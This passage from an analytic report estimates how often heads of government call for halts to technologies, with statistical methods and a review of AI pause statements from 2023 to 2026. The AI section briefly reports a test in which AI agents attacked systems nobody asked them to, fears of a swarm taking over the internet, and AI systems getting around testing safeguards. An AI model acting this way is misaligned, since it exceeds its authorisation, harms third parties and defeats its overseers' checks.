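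The sample can't be very small. If leaders call for a halt to 5 per cent of technologies, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains no such case is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 per cent. With a sample of 60, it falls to 5 per cent.

The Forum's lists are also strongly biased towards promising technologies. The 2012 list ranks technologies by their potential to solve global problems. For the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026), AI models nominated more than 1,200 technologies, which the organisers cut to about 80 and then, with researchers' advice, to 20. They removed anything that had featured in an earlier report and scored the final 20 partly on "business traction", a measure based on funding and the number of active companies. This measure favours technologies that attract investors, who rarely fund hydrogen bombs or human reproductive cloning. Neither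 the 2012 nor the 2016 list contains a weapon, so a rate based on these lists would be a poor guide to the technologies that most resemble AI in the fear they cause.

An older catalogue partly solves this. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations, some of them military, that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. A technology that never arrived should be dropped from the list only if records from the period show that nobody was close to building it. Somebody may have stopped some of the others, and dropping those would hide the cases that Maas is worried about.

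Researchers will still disagree about which catalogue to use. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about bias are often disputes about the right frame of comparison.

### Ten technologies

The table below tests the method on ten hand-picked technologies. Six come from the Forum's lists, and the other four (in vitro fertilisation, 5G, social media and mRNA vaccines) are additions that caused public arguments. The entries are based on general historical accounts, so "none known" means only that those accounts mention no call for a pause by a head of government.

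| Technology | Strongest known statement by a head of government | Grade | Halts and calls by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vitro fertilisation | None known | 0 | Costa Rica's constitutional court banned it in 2000 |
| Nanotechnology | None known | 0 | Campaigners sought a moratorium in the early 2000s |
| Synthetic biology | Obama asked for a review, 2010 | 1 | Campaigners sought a moratorium |
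| Graphene | None known | 0 | None known |
| Organs-on-chips | None known | 0 | None known |
| Blockchain | Rouhani, Iran, halted cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | 4 | Kosovo's government halted mining in 2022 |
| Self-driving cars | None known | 0 | India's transport minister refused to allow them, 2017 |
| 5G | None known | 0 | A regional minister in Brussels stopped a trial, 2019 |
| Social media | Rama, Albania, closed TikTok for a year, announced 2024 | 4 (one app) | Various |
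| mRNA vaccines | Magufuli, Tanzania, rejected Covid-19 vaccines, 2021 | 3 (doubtful) | US health secretary cancelled research funding, 2025 |

Some of the zeros are expected, such as the one for organs-on-chips, which few people have heard of. The zero for in vitro fertilisation is more surprising, because the technique was deeply controversial when the first baby was born in 1978. The US government funded no research on it for well over a decade, but no president had to call for this. A rule required an ethics board to approve each project, and officials let the board lapse in 1980. Barack Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the risks of synthetic biology after scientists built a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and the commission saw no need for a moratorium.

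More surprisingly, heads of government called for a pause on three of the ten technologies. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would ban cryptocurrency mining until late September, because the computers were using scarce electricity during blackouts. In December 2024 Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister, announced that the government would shut TikTok for a year, after one teenager killed another following a quarrel that had spread online. President John Magufuli of Tanzania told a crowd in January 2021 that vaccines were no good and warned the health ministry not to rush into using them. Tanzania imported no Covid-19 vaccines until after his death that March. The Tanzanian case is doubtful because Magufuli never announced a formal ban and objected to all the vaccines, whatever their technology.

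A strict count therefore gives 3 in 10, or 3 in 8 without graphene and organs-on-chips, which nobody seems to have opposed. This is much higher than the rate for reactors after Fukushima, but the test here is easier to meet. The reactor rate was a share of countries over a few months, whereas a technology counts here if one leader anywhere in the world called for a pause in any year.

The figure also depends on how much of a technology a leader has to stop to count. Rama closed one app, and Rouhani, to save power, stopped one use of blockchain. Neither asked the world to give up social media or blockchain. The model question on AI requires a halt to training the most capable models, so a prime minister who blocked one chatbot wouldn't count. By that standard, the table contains no clear case, and the rate is 0 in 10. Both figures are defensible, but a forecaster predicting a call to halt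 AI training should give more weight to the lower one.

The wording of the catalogue's entries also affects which pauses the table includes. In March 2021 Emmanuel Macron announced that France would suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine while European regulators investigated blood clots. The table omits this suspension because the vaccine doesn't use mRNA, but an entry for "Covid-19 vaccines" would have included it.

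### Counting the leaders who could have spoken

Calculating a rate per leader requires counting every leader in office, including those who never called for a pause. The simplest source is the list of United Nations members, which grew from 51 countries in 1945 to 82 in 1958, 185 in 1997 and 193 in 2011, and has not changed in size since. But the list leaves out some important governments. For 1958, it omits both Konrad Adenauer's West Germany, which joined in 1973, and Mao Zedong's People's Republic of China, which took over the Chinese seat in 1971.

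The political scientists Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward maintain a list of independent states since 1816 that doesn't depend on membership in international organizations. A version for statistical software, *gwstates*, gives each country's dates of independence and marks microstates with fewer than 250,000 people. Our World in Data uses the same list and groups the countries by region.

The best-known source for the leaders themselves is the Archigos dataset. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, described it as covering 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and the current version runs to the end of 2015, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page. The dataset records the person who actually held power, usually the prime minister in a parliamentary system and the president in a presidential one. For Finland, France and Portugal it records the president,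 and for communist states it generally records the head of the party.

This definition would change some of the counts above. Mikhail Gorbachev would clearly qualify in 1985, when he led the party but not the government. Wen Jiabao would not qualify in 2011, because Hu Jintao led the Chinese party, so the strict count for reactors would fall from 3 in 29 to 2 in 29. A researcher can use either definition, but has to apply the same one to leaders who called for a halt and those who didn't.

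Exposure is also better counted in months than in years, because many leaders serve only briefly. Half of the leaders in Archigos served for less than about two years, and one in twenty for less than three weeks. If every leader in office during a calendar year counts as a full leader-year, Britain gets three for 2022, when Boris Johnson, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak all held office. Counting months avoids most of this overcounting. REIGN, a dataset that the peace foundation One Earth Future used to publish, has one record per leader per month from January 1950. By April 2019 it held more than 130,000 records, or roughly 10,800 leader-years. Its compilers stopped updating it in 2021, and the data end that August, according to *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)*.

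The broad count includes ministers, so it needs a different source. Nyrup and Bramwell's *WhoGov dataset* lists 58,670 cabinet members in 177 countries from 1966 to 2023. It records each cabinet only in July, so Truss never appears as prime minister. It also omits countries with 400,000 people or fewer, including Palau and Micronesia, two of the four countries whose leaders called for a halt to seabed mining.

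None of these datasets reaches the present. For recent years, a researcher could try EveryPolitician, a database of nearly 690,000 office-holders, including judges and legislators. OpenSanctions' *As the CIA closes The World Factbook, we’re opening our global map* (February 2026) described it as still a test version, so researchers should check its names against official lists.

### Calls that nobody noticed

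A search can also miss real calls, which makes the rate too low. Reporters closely follow the leaders of large English-speaking countries, but a prime minister who calls for a moratorium in Lao at the opening of a provincial hospital may get only a brief mention in a local newspaper. Rouhani, Rama and Magufuli spoke in Persian, Albanian and Swahili and all made international news, but probably not every such leader does.

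Biologists face the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and their solution works here. Two people search separately, using different sources. One might use English-language news, while the other uses government websites in local languages and the speeches that countries give each year at the UN General Assembly. If they find n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> calls, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

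N = (n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub>) / m.

Suppose the English search finds 12 calls and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two searches together found 16 different calls, so about four are still missing.

The formula assumes that a call found in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. This is almost certainly false, because a speech by the French president will appear in both. Such calls make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Calculating large and small countries separately reduces the problem. In the same example, suppose the searches found 9 and 6 calls in large countries, with 5 in common, and 3 and 4 in small countries, with 1 in common. The estimates are 10.8 and 12, or about 23 in total, which implies that the searches missed half of the calls in small countries. The estimate for small countries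 is very fragile, however, because one more call in common would have reduced it from 12 to 6.

A slower check is to draw 15 countries at random from a group of 150 small ones and have people who know the languages read everything those countries' leaders said about a few technologies. If they find one call for a pause that the main search missed, the search might have missed about nine more in the other 135 countries, though a single find is very weak evidence for that estimate.

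Every missed call affects the rate per leader, but it affects the rate per technology only if no other leader called for a pause on the same technology. For example, overlooking a speech on cloning by the leader of Laos would not change the rate per technology, because the G8 also made an appeal on cloning. The model question on AI would be settled by a call from the leader of any UN member state. If past searches missed the leaders of small countries, the historical rate will be too low for that question.

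## Calculating the rate and its uncertainty

Even a perfect search would find few calls for a pause. After Fukushima, for example, there were three among the 29 countries with reactors. A rate based on so few calls needs an uncertainty range and a clear definition of what it measures.

### From a count to an estimate

Someone following the news in mid-2011 could have counted five halts. EESI (2011), an environmental policy institute in Washington, named Germany, Switzerland and Italy as countries moving away from nuclear power, and MIT Technology Review (2011) reported halts in Japan and China. Murakami (2021), in *Recent Nuclear Policy Trends in Major Countries Post Fukushima Accident*, put the number of countries using nuclear power at 30, so five halts would be a rate of 16.7 per cent.

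The Jeffreys estimate, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, adjusts this fraction slightly:

p = (k + ½) / (n + 1),

where p is the estimated rate, k is the number of countries whose leader called for a halt, and n is the number of countries whose leader could have. For five in 30, p is 5.5/31, or about 18 per cent. The adjustment amounts to adding one imaginary country in which half a call took place. It hardly matters when n is large, but it stops the estimate from being exactly zero when nobody has called for a halt.

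The imaginary country represents a prior, meaning a description of what the forecaster believed about the rate before seeing the data. Combining the Jeffreys prior with the data gives a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate is. The 95 per cent interval runs from

B(0.025; k + ½, n − k + ½) to B(0.975; k + ½, n − k + ½),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. Most spreadsheets have a function for this. If k is zero, the lower limit is zero, and if k equals n, the upper limit is 100 per cent. For five in 30 the interval is 7 to 33 per cent, according to the limits that Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, published for samples of up to 30.

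Introductory textbooks usually teach a simpler interval, k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Brown and colleagues showed that it is unreliable even in large samples. When the true rate is 0.5 per cent, for example, the 95 per cent interval contains it 94.5 per cent of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2 per cent with 592. They recommend the Jeffreys interval, or a similar one by Edwin Wilson, for samples of 40 or fewer.

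The coding rules remove two of the five countries. Italy had no working reactors, so it belongs among the countries planning them, and Switzerland's seven councillors govern jointly. The IAEA listed 29 countries with reactors, not 30. The strict count is therefore 3 in 29, which gives an estimated rate of 3.5/30, or 12 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 25 per cent. The textbook interval would start below zero. The broad count of 4 in 29 gives 15 per cent, with an interval of 5 to 30 per cent.

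The estimate is much more sensitive to the numerator than to the denominator. Adding Taiwan to make 30 countries lowers the strict estimate from 11.7 to 11.3 per cent, whereas removing Naoto Kan lowers it to 8.3. MIT Technology Review reported that Kan scrapped plans for 14 new reactors in May 2011, which weakens the argument that he should be removed because he asked for the closure of only one plant.

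Among the planners, the strict count of 3 in 34 gives an estimate of 10 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 22 per cent. The NEA also mentions that Kuwait abandoned its plans, but doesn't say who decided. If the prime minister announced this before the end of June 2011, the estimate rises to 13 per cent. The intervals cover only chance variation in a small sample, not doubts of this sort.

### Rates per leader-year

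A share of countries says nothing about time. The Poisson rate does, because it divides the calls by the exposure:

λ = k / E,

where λ (lambda) is the number of calls per leader-year, k is now the number of calls, and E is the number of leader-years in which somebody could have made one. If calls arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−λNt),

where N is the number of leaders, t is the period in years, and exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

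The case tables on nuclear power, military technology, biology, and farming and mining contain 50 strict calls since 1950, excluding the Strasbourg summit on cloning, whose participants nobody has checked. The REIGN dataset has about 10,800 leader-years up to April 2019, and 193 leaders over the following seven and a half years add about 1,500. The rate λ is therefore 50/12,300, or 0.0041 calls per leader-year, which is about one call for a halt to some technology per 250 years in office. With 193 leaders, the expected number of calls is 0.785 a year, so the chance that at least one leader makes such a call in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.785), or 54 per cent.

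This rate avoids one of the problems with the others. Its denominator includes every leader, so choosing famous controversies can't inflate it.

This rate covers all technologies together, but most forecasts concern only one. The 50 calls involved nine technologies, an average of between five and six calls each. At that average rate, the chance of a call on any given one of them in a world of 193 leaders is about 8 per cent a year. This figure is rough. It is biased upward because it includes only technologies that at least one leader wanted to halt, and downward because the exposure includes decades before anyone was thinking about cloning sheep or mining the seabed.

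The rate also varies over time. From 11 March to 30 June 2011, the 29 leaders of countries with reactors made three calls in 8.8 leader-years. This is 0.34 calls per leader-year, more than eighty times the long-run rate. Applied to 193 leaders for a whole year, it would imply about 66 calls, an implausibly high number. A rate measured just after an accident is useful only for estimating calls in the months after another accident.

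### What a clean record proves

Suppose no head of government called for a pause on AI between March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause, and early December 2026. Over those 3.7 years, 193 leaders would account for 193 × 3.7, or about 714, leader-years without a call. That seems like strong evidence that leaders don't call for such pauses.

Doctors have a simple formula for such cases, the rule of three. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing an event, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly

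upper bound = 3 / n.

Any rate above this bound would have produced at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They stated it for series of more than 30 patients. With only ten trials, the rule gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

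For AI the upper bound is 3/714, or 0.0042 calls per leader-year. The chance of at least one call in the next year could therefore be as high as

1 − exp(−0.0042 × 193 × 1) = 56 per cent.

A record of 714 leader-years without a call for a pause is compatible with a better than even chance that at least one leader will call for one within the next twelve months. The calculation divides by 193 to get a rate per leader and then multiplies by 193 to get the chance for the whole world, so the number of leaders cancels out and only the length of the record, 3.7 years, matters. The upper bound on that chance would fall to 10 per cent only after more than 28 years in which no leader called for a pause.

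The Jeffreys estimate is a more reasonable forecast than the upper bound. It is 0.5/715, or 0.0007 calls per leader-year, which gives a 13 per cent chance of at least one call in the coming year. But it depends heavily on the imaginary half a call that the prior adds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) showed that priors meant to express no opinion can give very different answers when nothing has happened yet. The uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, adds one imaginary call in two leader-years and raises the chance to 24 per cent. A prior that adds a tenth of a call in a fifth of a leader-year lowers it to 3 per cent. All three priors seem neutral, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

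Winkler and colleagues recommend including existing knowledge in the estimate. In their example, a dye used in X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old one, but nobody had a reason to expect it to be so much worse. They instead started from the old dye's risk, which they gave the same weight as data from 28 patients, and estimated the new dye's risk at 0.02 per cent. An estimate of how often leaders endorse pausing AI can similarly start from the rate for older technologies.

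They also warn against choosing the upper bound to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 per cent if the false-alarm rate was at the rule-of-three bound, and 5.3 per cent if it was at the best estimate. Using the upper bound therefore made her danger look only a third as large. Similarly, a campaigner who plans around the 56 per cent could waste a year waiting for a prime minister to endorse a pause.

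### Leaders are not independent

All of these formulas assume that leaders' calls are independent, but leaders react to the same accidents and to each other. The assumption fails badly for the 50 strict calls, which average 0.65 a year over the 77 calendar years from 1950 to 2026. If they had arrived at random, about 37 of those years would have contained at least one, but only 24 did. More than half of the calls came in just four years: 1986, 1997, 2011 and 2022. The variance of the yearly counts is 3.6 times their average, whereas for random arrivals the two should be about equal. The 50 calls therefore carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval around the long-run rate has to be nearly twice as wide as the formulas give.

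Grouping the calls into waves of controversy gives a similar number. There were 16 to 22 waves, depending for instance on whether the fear of fallout from 1954 to 1963 counts as one wave or three. At that rate, the chance that a new wave with at least one call begins in any given year is 19 to 25 per cent, less than half of the 54 per cent above.

Calls for a pause can cluster and then stop, as they did with seabed mining. All four heads of government in the strict count made their calls between June and November 2022. The number of countries supporting a pause has almost quadrupled since then, but no other head of government appears in the record. If calls came at a constant rate of four in four and a half years, a gap this long would be very unlikely. However, the record may be missing some later speeches.

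Refusals to call for a halt also cluster. Ten days after the Fukushima accident, the European Union's energy ministers decided at an emergency meeting in Brussels to stress-test every nuclear plant in the union, as Murakami describes. Of the 29 countries with reactors, 14 were EU members, and 13 of their leaders did not call for a halt. The joint decision had given all 13 the same alternative. Counting their refusals as independent evidence that leaders resist halts is as misleading as counting the eight signatures at Denver as eight separate calls to ban cloning.

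The Fukushima calculation gives a much higher rate if the unit is accidents instead of countries. There have been three famous reactor accidents. The table of nuclear cases has a strict call after Three Mile Island (by Thorbjörn Fälldin) and after Fukushima, but none after Chernobyl. Two in three gives a Jeffreys estimate of 2.5/4, or 63 per cent, with an interval of 18 to 96 per cent. This is the chance that at least one leader somewhere calls for a halt after a famous accident, while the 12 per cent was the chance for each country.

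If leaders were independent, a rate of 0.117 per leader would imply that the chance of at least one call among 29 leaders was 1 − (1 − 0.117)<sup>29</sup>, or 97 per cent. Somebody who used this figure would have been almost certain of a call after Chernobyl. One failed prediction proves little, particularly as nobody has searched the speeches of 1986 as carefully as those of 2011. But the wide interval is more appropriate, because a study of Fukushima covers 29 countries but only one accident.

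### The rates in one table

Each cell of the table gives the count, then the Jeffreys estimate with its 95 per cent interval in brackets. The last row uses the Poisson rate instead, and its interval allows for the clustering of calls. The other intervals are too narrow because they treat the cases as independent.

| What is counted | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| **Per country or state** | | |
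| Countries with reactors, March to June 2011 | 3 in 29: 12% (3–25%) | 4 in 29: 15% (5–30%) |
| Countries planning reactors, same months | 3 in 34: 10% (3–22%) | 4 in 34: 13% (4–26%) |
| Nuclear-armed states halting tests, about 70 years | 7 in 9: 75% (46–95%) | 8 in 9: 85% (59–99%) |
| Members of the seabed authority, 2022–26 | 4 in about 170: 3% (1–5%) | 46 in about 170: 27% (21–34%) |
| **Per technology, appeal or accident** | | |
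| Ten technologies, any halt | 3 in 10: 32% (9–61%) | 4 in 10: 41% (15–70%) |
| Ten technologies, halt to the whole technology | 0 in 10: 5% (0–22%) | 1 in 10: 14% (1–38%) |
| Biologists' appeals | 1 in 9: 15% (1–41%) | 5 in 9: 55% (25–83%) |
| Famous reactor accidents | 2 in 3: 63% (18–96%) | 3 in 3: 88% (46–100%) |
| **Per leader-year** | | |
| All technologies, 1950–2026 | 50 in 12,300: 0.4% (0.2–0.7%) | About 110 in 12,300: 0.9% |

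For the ten technologies, the broad count adds the Indian transport minister's refusal to allow self-driving cars, and for the accidents it adds the Dutch government's decision to shelve its reactors after Chernobyl. The broad rate per leader-year has no interval because 42 of its roughly 110 calls are national positions on seabed mining, mostly read out by delegates, and no standard formula works well for a cluster that large. It is also effectively a rate per government, because it counts calls by ministers, who aren't in the denominator.

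Switching from the strict to the broad count barely changes the rate for reactors, where leaders made most of the announcements themselves, but it multiplies the rate for seabed mining by about ten. Using the wrong count would therefore cause a much larger forecasting error for seabed mining than for nuclear power.

### Which rate is the right one?

The strict estimates per country or state range from 3 to 75 per cent, and those per technology, appeal or accident range from 5 to 63 per cent. They come from different reference classes, so better arithmetic won't make them agree. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how to choose between such classes, which is called the reference class problem.

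Angela Merkel's estimated chance of calling for a halt in March 2011, for example, depends on which group she is placed in. Of the 29 countries with reactors, three had leaders who called for a halt, or about 10 per cent. Of the eight G8 leaders, three did (Merkel, Kan and Silvio Berlusconi), or 38 per cent. The NEA lists two countries, Germany and Belgium, as having strengthened an existing plan to phase out nuclear power, and one of them had a leader who called for a halt by the end of June, or 50 per cent. Merkel belonged to all three groups, and the data do not show which one gives her real probability.

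*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, at least in any version that gives useful guidance. Many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek separated two questions. In Merkel's case, the first is what her probability really was. On Hájek's view, this has no answer until somebody adds a condition, because probability always depends on one, so 10 per cent given that her country had reactors and 38 per cent given that it was in the G8 can both be correct. The second is which of these figures a person should act on, and Hájek conceded that this question remains.

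Treating a forecast as a degree of belief about a single case does not seem to remove the need for a reference class, because the forecaster must still decide which objective considerations should guide the belief. Devanesan (2023) makes this point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, in reply to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who argued that medical predictions are beliefs of this kind and so need no class. A forecaster who feels 20 per cent sure that a leader will call for a pause has still given some past cases more weight than others, but nobody else can see which ones.

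A more practical reply is to let the data choose. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed this in 2009 for court cases, using a statistical measure called Akaike's information criterion (AIC). A blog post at the University of Kent saw its advantage as letting practitioners choose between classes in a consistent way. The formula is

AIC = 2m − 2 ln L,

where m is the number of separate rates a model uses, L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. The model with the lower score is better. Each extra rate improves the fit but costs two points, so splitting a class is worthwhile only if the groups really differ.

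For the countries with reactors and the countries planning them, a single shared rate scores 41.6 and two separate rates score 43.6. Lower scores are better, so these two groups should be pooled. Their combined strict count of 6 in 63 gives a rate of 10 per cent, with a somewhat narrower interval of 4 to 19 per cent. For the countries with reactors and the nuclear-armed states, a shared rate scores 45.8 and separate rates score 32.8, so those two groups should be kept separate.

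Comparing AIC scores is a sensible way to avoid some bad choices of reference class. It can show that reactors and bomb tests had different rates, but it can't settle the more important question of which one a new technology resembles, because that technology has no outcomes yet. The scores also assume independence and ignore the fact that the two counts cover very different periods.

When the data don't show which reference class is best, a forecaster can average several and publish the weights. The classes have to measure the same thing, so a rate per country can't be averaged with a rate per technology. Three rows of the table estimate how often any head of government in the world called for a halt: the biologists' appeals (15 per cent), the ten technologies under the stricter standard (5 per cent) and the reactor accidents (63 per cent). With weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the average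 is 21 per cent. Swapping the first and last weights raises it to 36 per cent. The three rows cover different periods, so neither average is a rate per year. Publishing the weights lets a reader who disagrees with the average see that the disagreement is about how closely a technology resembles a reactor accident.

Forecasters can also test a class by setting aside some of its cases and predicting them from the rest. The 12 per cent rate for countries with reactors predicts four calls among the 34 planners, and there were three. It predicts 20 calls among the members of the seabed authority, but there were only four, even though those leaders had years to speak instead of months. It predicts one test halt among the nine nuclear-armed states, but there were seven. The rate was accurate for other countries reacting to the same accident but not for other technologies.

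The Brier score measures such predictions by averaging the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a call as 1 and no call as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Predicting each of the three reactor accidents from the other two scores 0.40, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. Most of the error comes from Chernobyl, which led to no call even though the other two accidents imply an 83 per cent chance of one. Predicting each of the nine biologists' appeals from the other eight scores 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 for always saying "never". Nine appeals are also too few to distinguish between fairly different rates. Forecasting a 5 per cent chance for every appeal would have scored 0.103, and forecasting 15 per cent would have scored 0.100.

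## What heads of government have said about pausing AI

The rates above are for reactors, bombs, viruses and crops. The record for AI runs from an open letter in March 2023 to early December 2026, a little over three and a half years. In that time, no sitting head of government is known to have gone beyond grade 1 (a warning or a call for regulation), apart from one doubtful case. The heads of some AI companies went further. The grades for 2023 to 2025 are based on the general historical record, and those for 2026 mostly on published texts and news reports.

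### From the open letter to the statements of 2025

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Among heads of government, Joe Biden, then the American president, came closest to replying. On 4 April he said that AI "could be" dangerous and that companies had to "make sure their products are safe before making them public", which scores a 1. No leader is known to have called for a halt within two years, so the letter failed the test used above for biologists' appeals. Adding it to those appeals would lower their success rate from 1 in 9 to 1 in 10.

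On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority is independent of the government, and a deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called its decision disproportionate. The order was also about privacy, and OpenAI kept training models. For these reasons, neither the strict nor the broad count includes the order.

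Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned in October 2023 that in extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", but said in the same speech that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below a set limit. This is a promise to halt under certain conditions, but the companies set the limits themselves and judge whether they have crossed them. Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president, co-hosted the summit and score no more than 1 for welcoming the promise.

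In June 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called for the European Union to pause its AI Act, whose rules he found confusing. He scores 0 because he wanted to pause regulation of AI rather than AI itself, although a keyword search for calls to pause AI would return his statement.

Former leaders signed two public statements on AI in autumn 2025. In September more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They included Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy, who had all left office years earlier. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Robinson signed this too, as did Susan Rice, a former American national security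 adviser. None of the best-known signatories of either statement was running a government at the time. A sitting prime minister who signed the October statement would get a 3 for a pause, because the prohibition has conditions for ending. The model question on AI would still resolve No, because it excludes calls that cover only superintelligence.

### The executives' slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic said a real pause would require several big companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The company did not ask for such a pause.

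Three months later, on 12 September, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that during a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

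He also ruled out the reading that many headlines would give him. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
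- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The essay would score a 2 if a head of government had written it. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He argued that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

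AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him in public. Their support was a little narrower than that suggests. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that Altman called the embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised to copy them. That commits OpenAI to inspection but not to a particular speed. Hassabis said "the direction is correct" but wanted to reassess parts of the plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent evaluators, and wanted to speed up the spread of AI's benefits.

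### Trump and Beijing reply

Donald Trump answered the next day with the "negative forces" remark quoted earlier (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). On Monday 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). These statements count as one case, scored 0 and recorded as a refusal.

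The Chinese reply the same day is harder to interpret. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The quoted words don't rule out a slowdown, though White took them to mean that China had no plans for one. Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and had asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so Guo may have been objecting mainly to those remarks. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted an industry analyst, Lian Jye Su, as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and noted that Beijing had just updated its own framework for AI risks.

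Chinese officials were also worried. Castillo and Chan reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had recently called for a faster start on a system for managing AI's security risks. Chen's statement scores a 1, so neither count includes it.

### Twenty-two signatures and no pause

The UN General Assembly opened its annual meeting of leaders the following week. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre published the joint appeal described at the start of this report.

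Its first 22 signatories break down as follows:

| Office | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 14 | Støre, Orpo, Albanese, Carney, Frederiksen, Michal, Merz, Frostadóttir, Martin, Jetten, Wong, Sánchez, Ruto, Ramaphosa |
| President with a separate prime minister | 4 | Stubb, Tokayev, Rinkēvičs, Sandu |
| Foreign minister | 3 | Al Zayani (Bahrain), Fidan (Turkey), Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
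| President of the European Commission | 1 | Von der Leyen |

In the text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories never ask anyone to slow down, although the opening paragraphs could easily lead to a request for a halt. Those paragraphs describe AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They also say that the rapid development of frontier AI carries serious risks unless somebody manages it properly, and that prominent scientists and executives fear it could go too fast to be managed properly.

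They then ask for milder measures. They want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A company could comply with all of this and still train the most dangerous model ever built, provided that it let evaluators in before release. Crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting of governments. The appeal therefore stays at grade 1 and adds nothing to either count.

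This is surprising given the earlier cases. Leaders have usually found it easy to call for a halt when their own country had little to stop, as Nehru did on nuclear tests and Surangel Whipps on seabed mining. None of the 20 countries is home to one of the leading American or Chinese laboratories, so calling for a pause would have done their leaders little harm at home. One possible reason they didn't is that they expect to be customers for AI. They ask for oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a concern leaders did not raise about cloning babies. Another is that a joint text has to be acceptable to its most cautious signatory. Some of the 22 may privately want more and might go further in a speech of their own, since the grade of 1 reflects only what all of them would sign.

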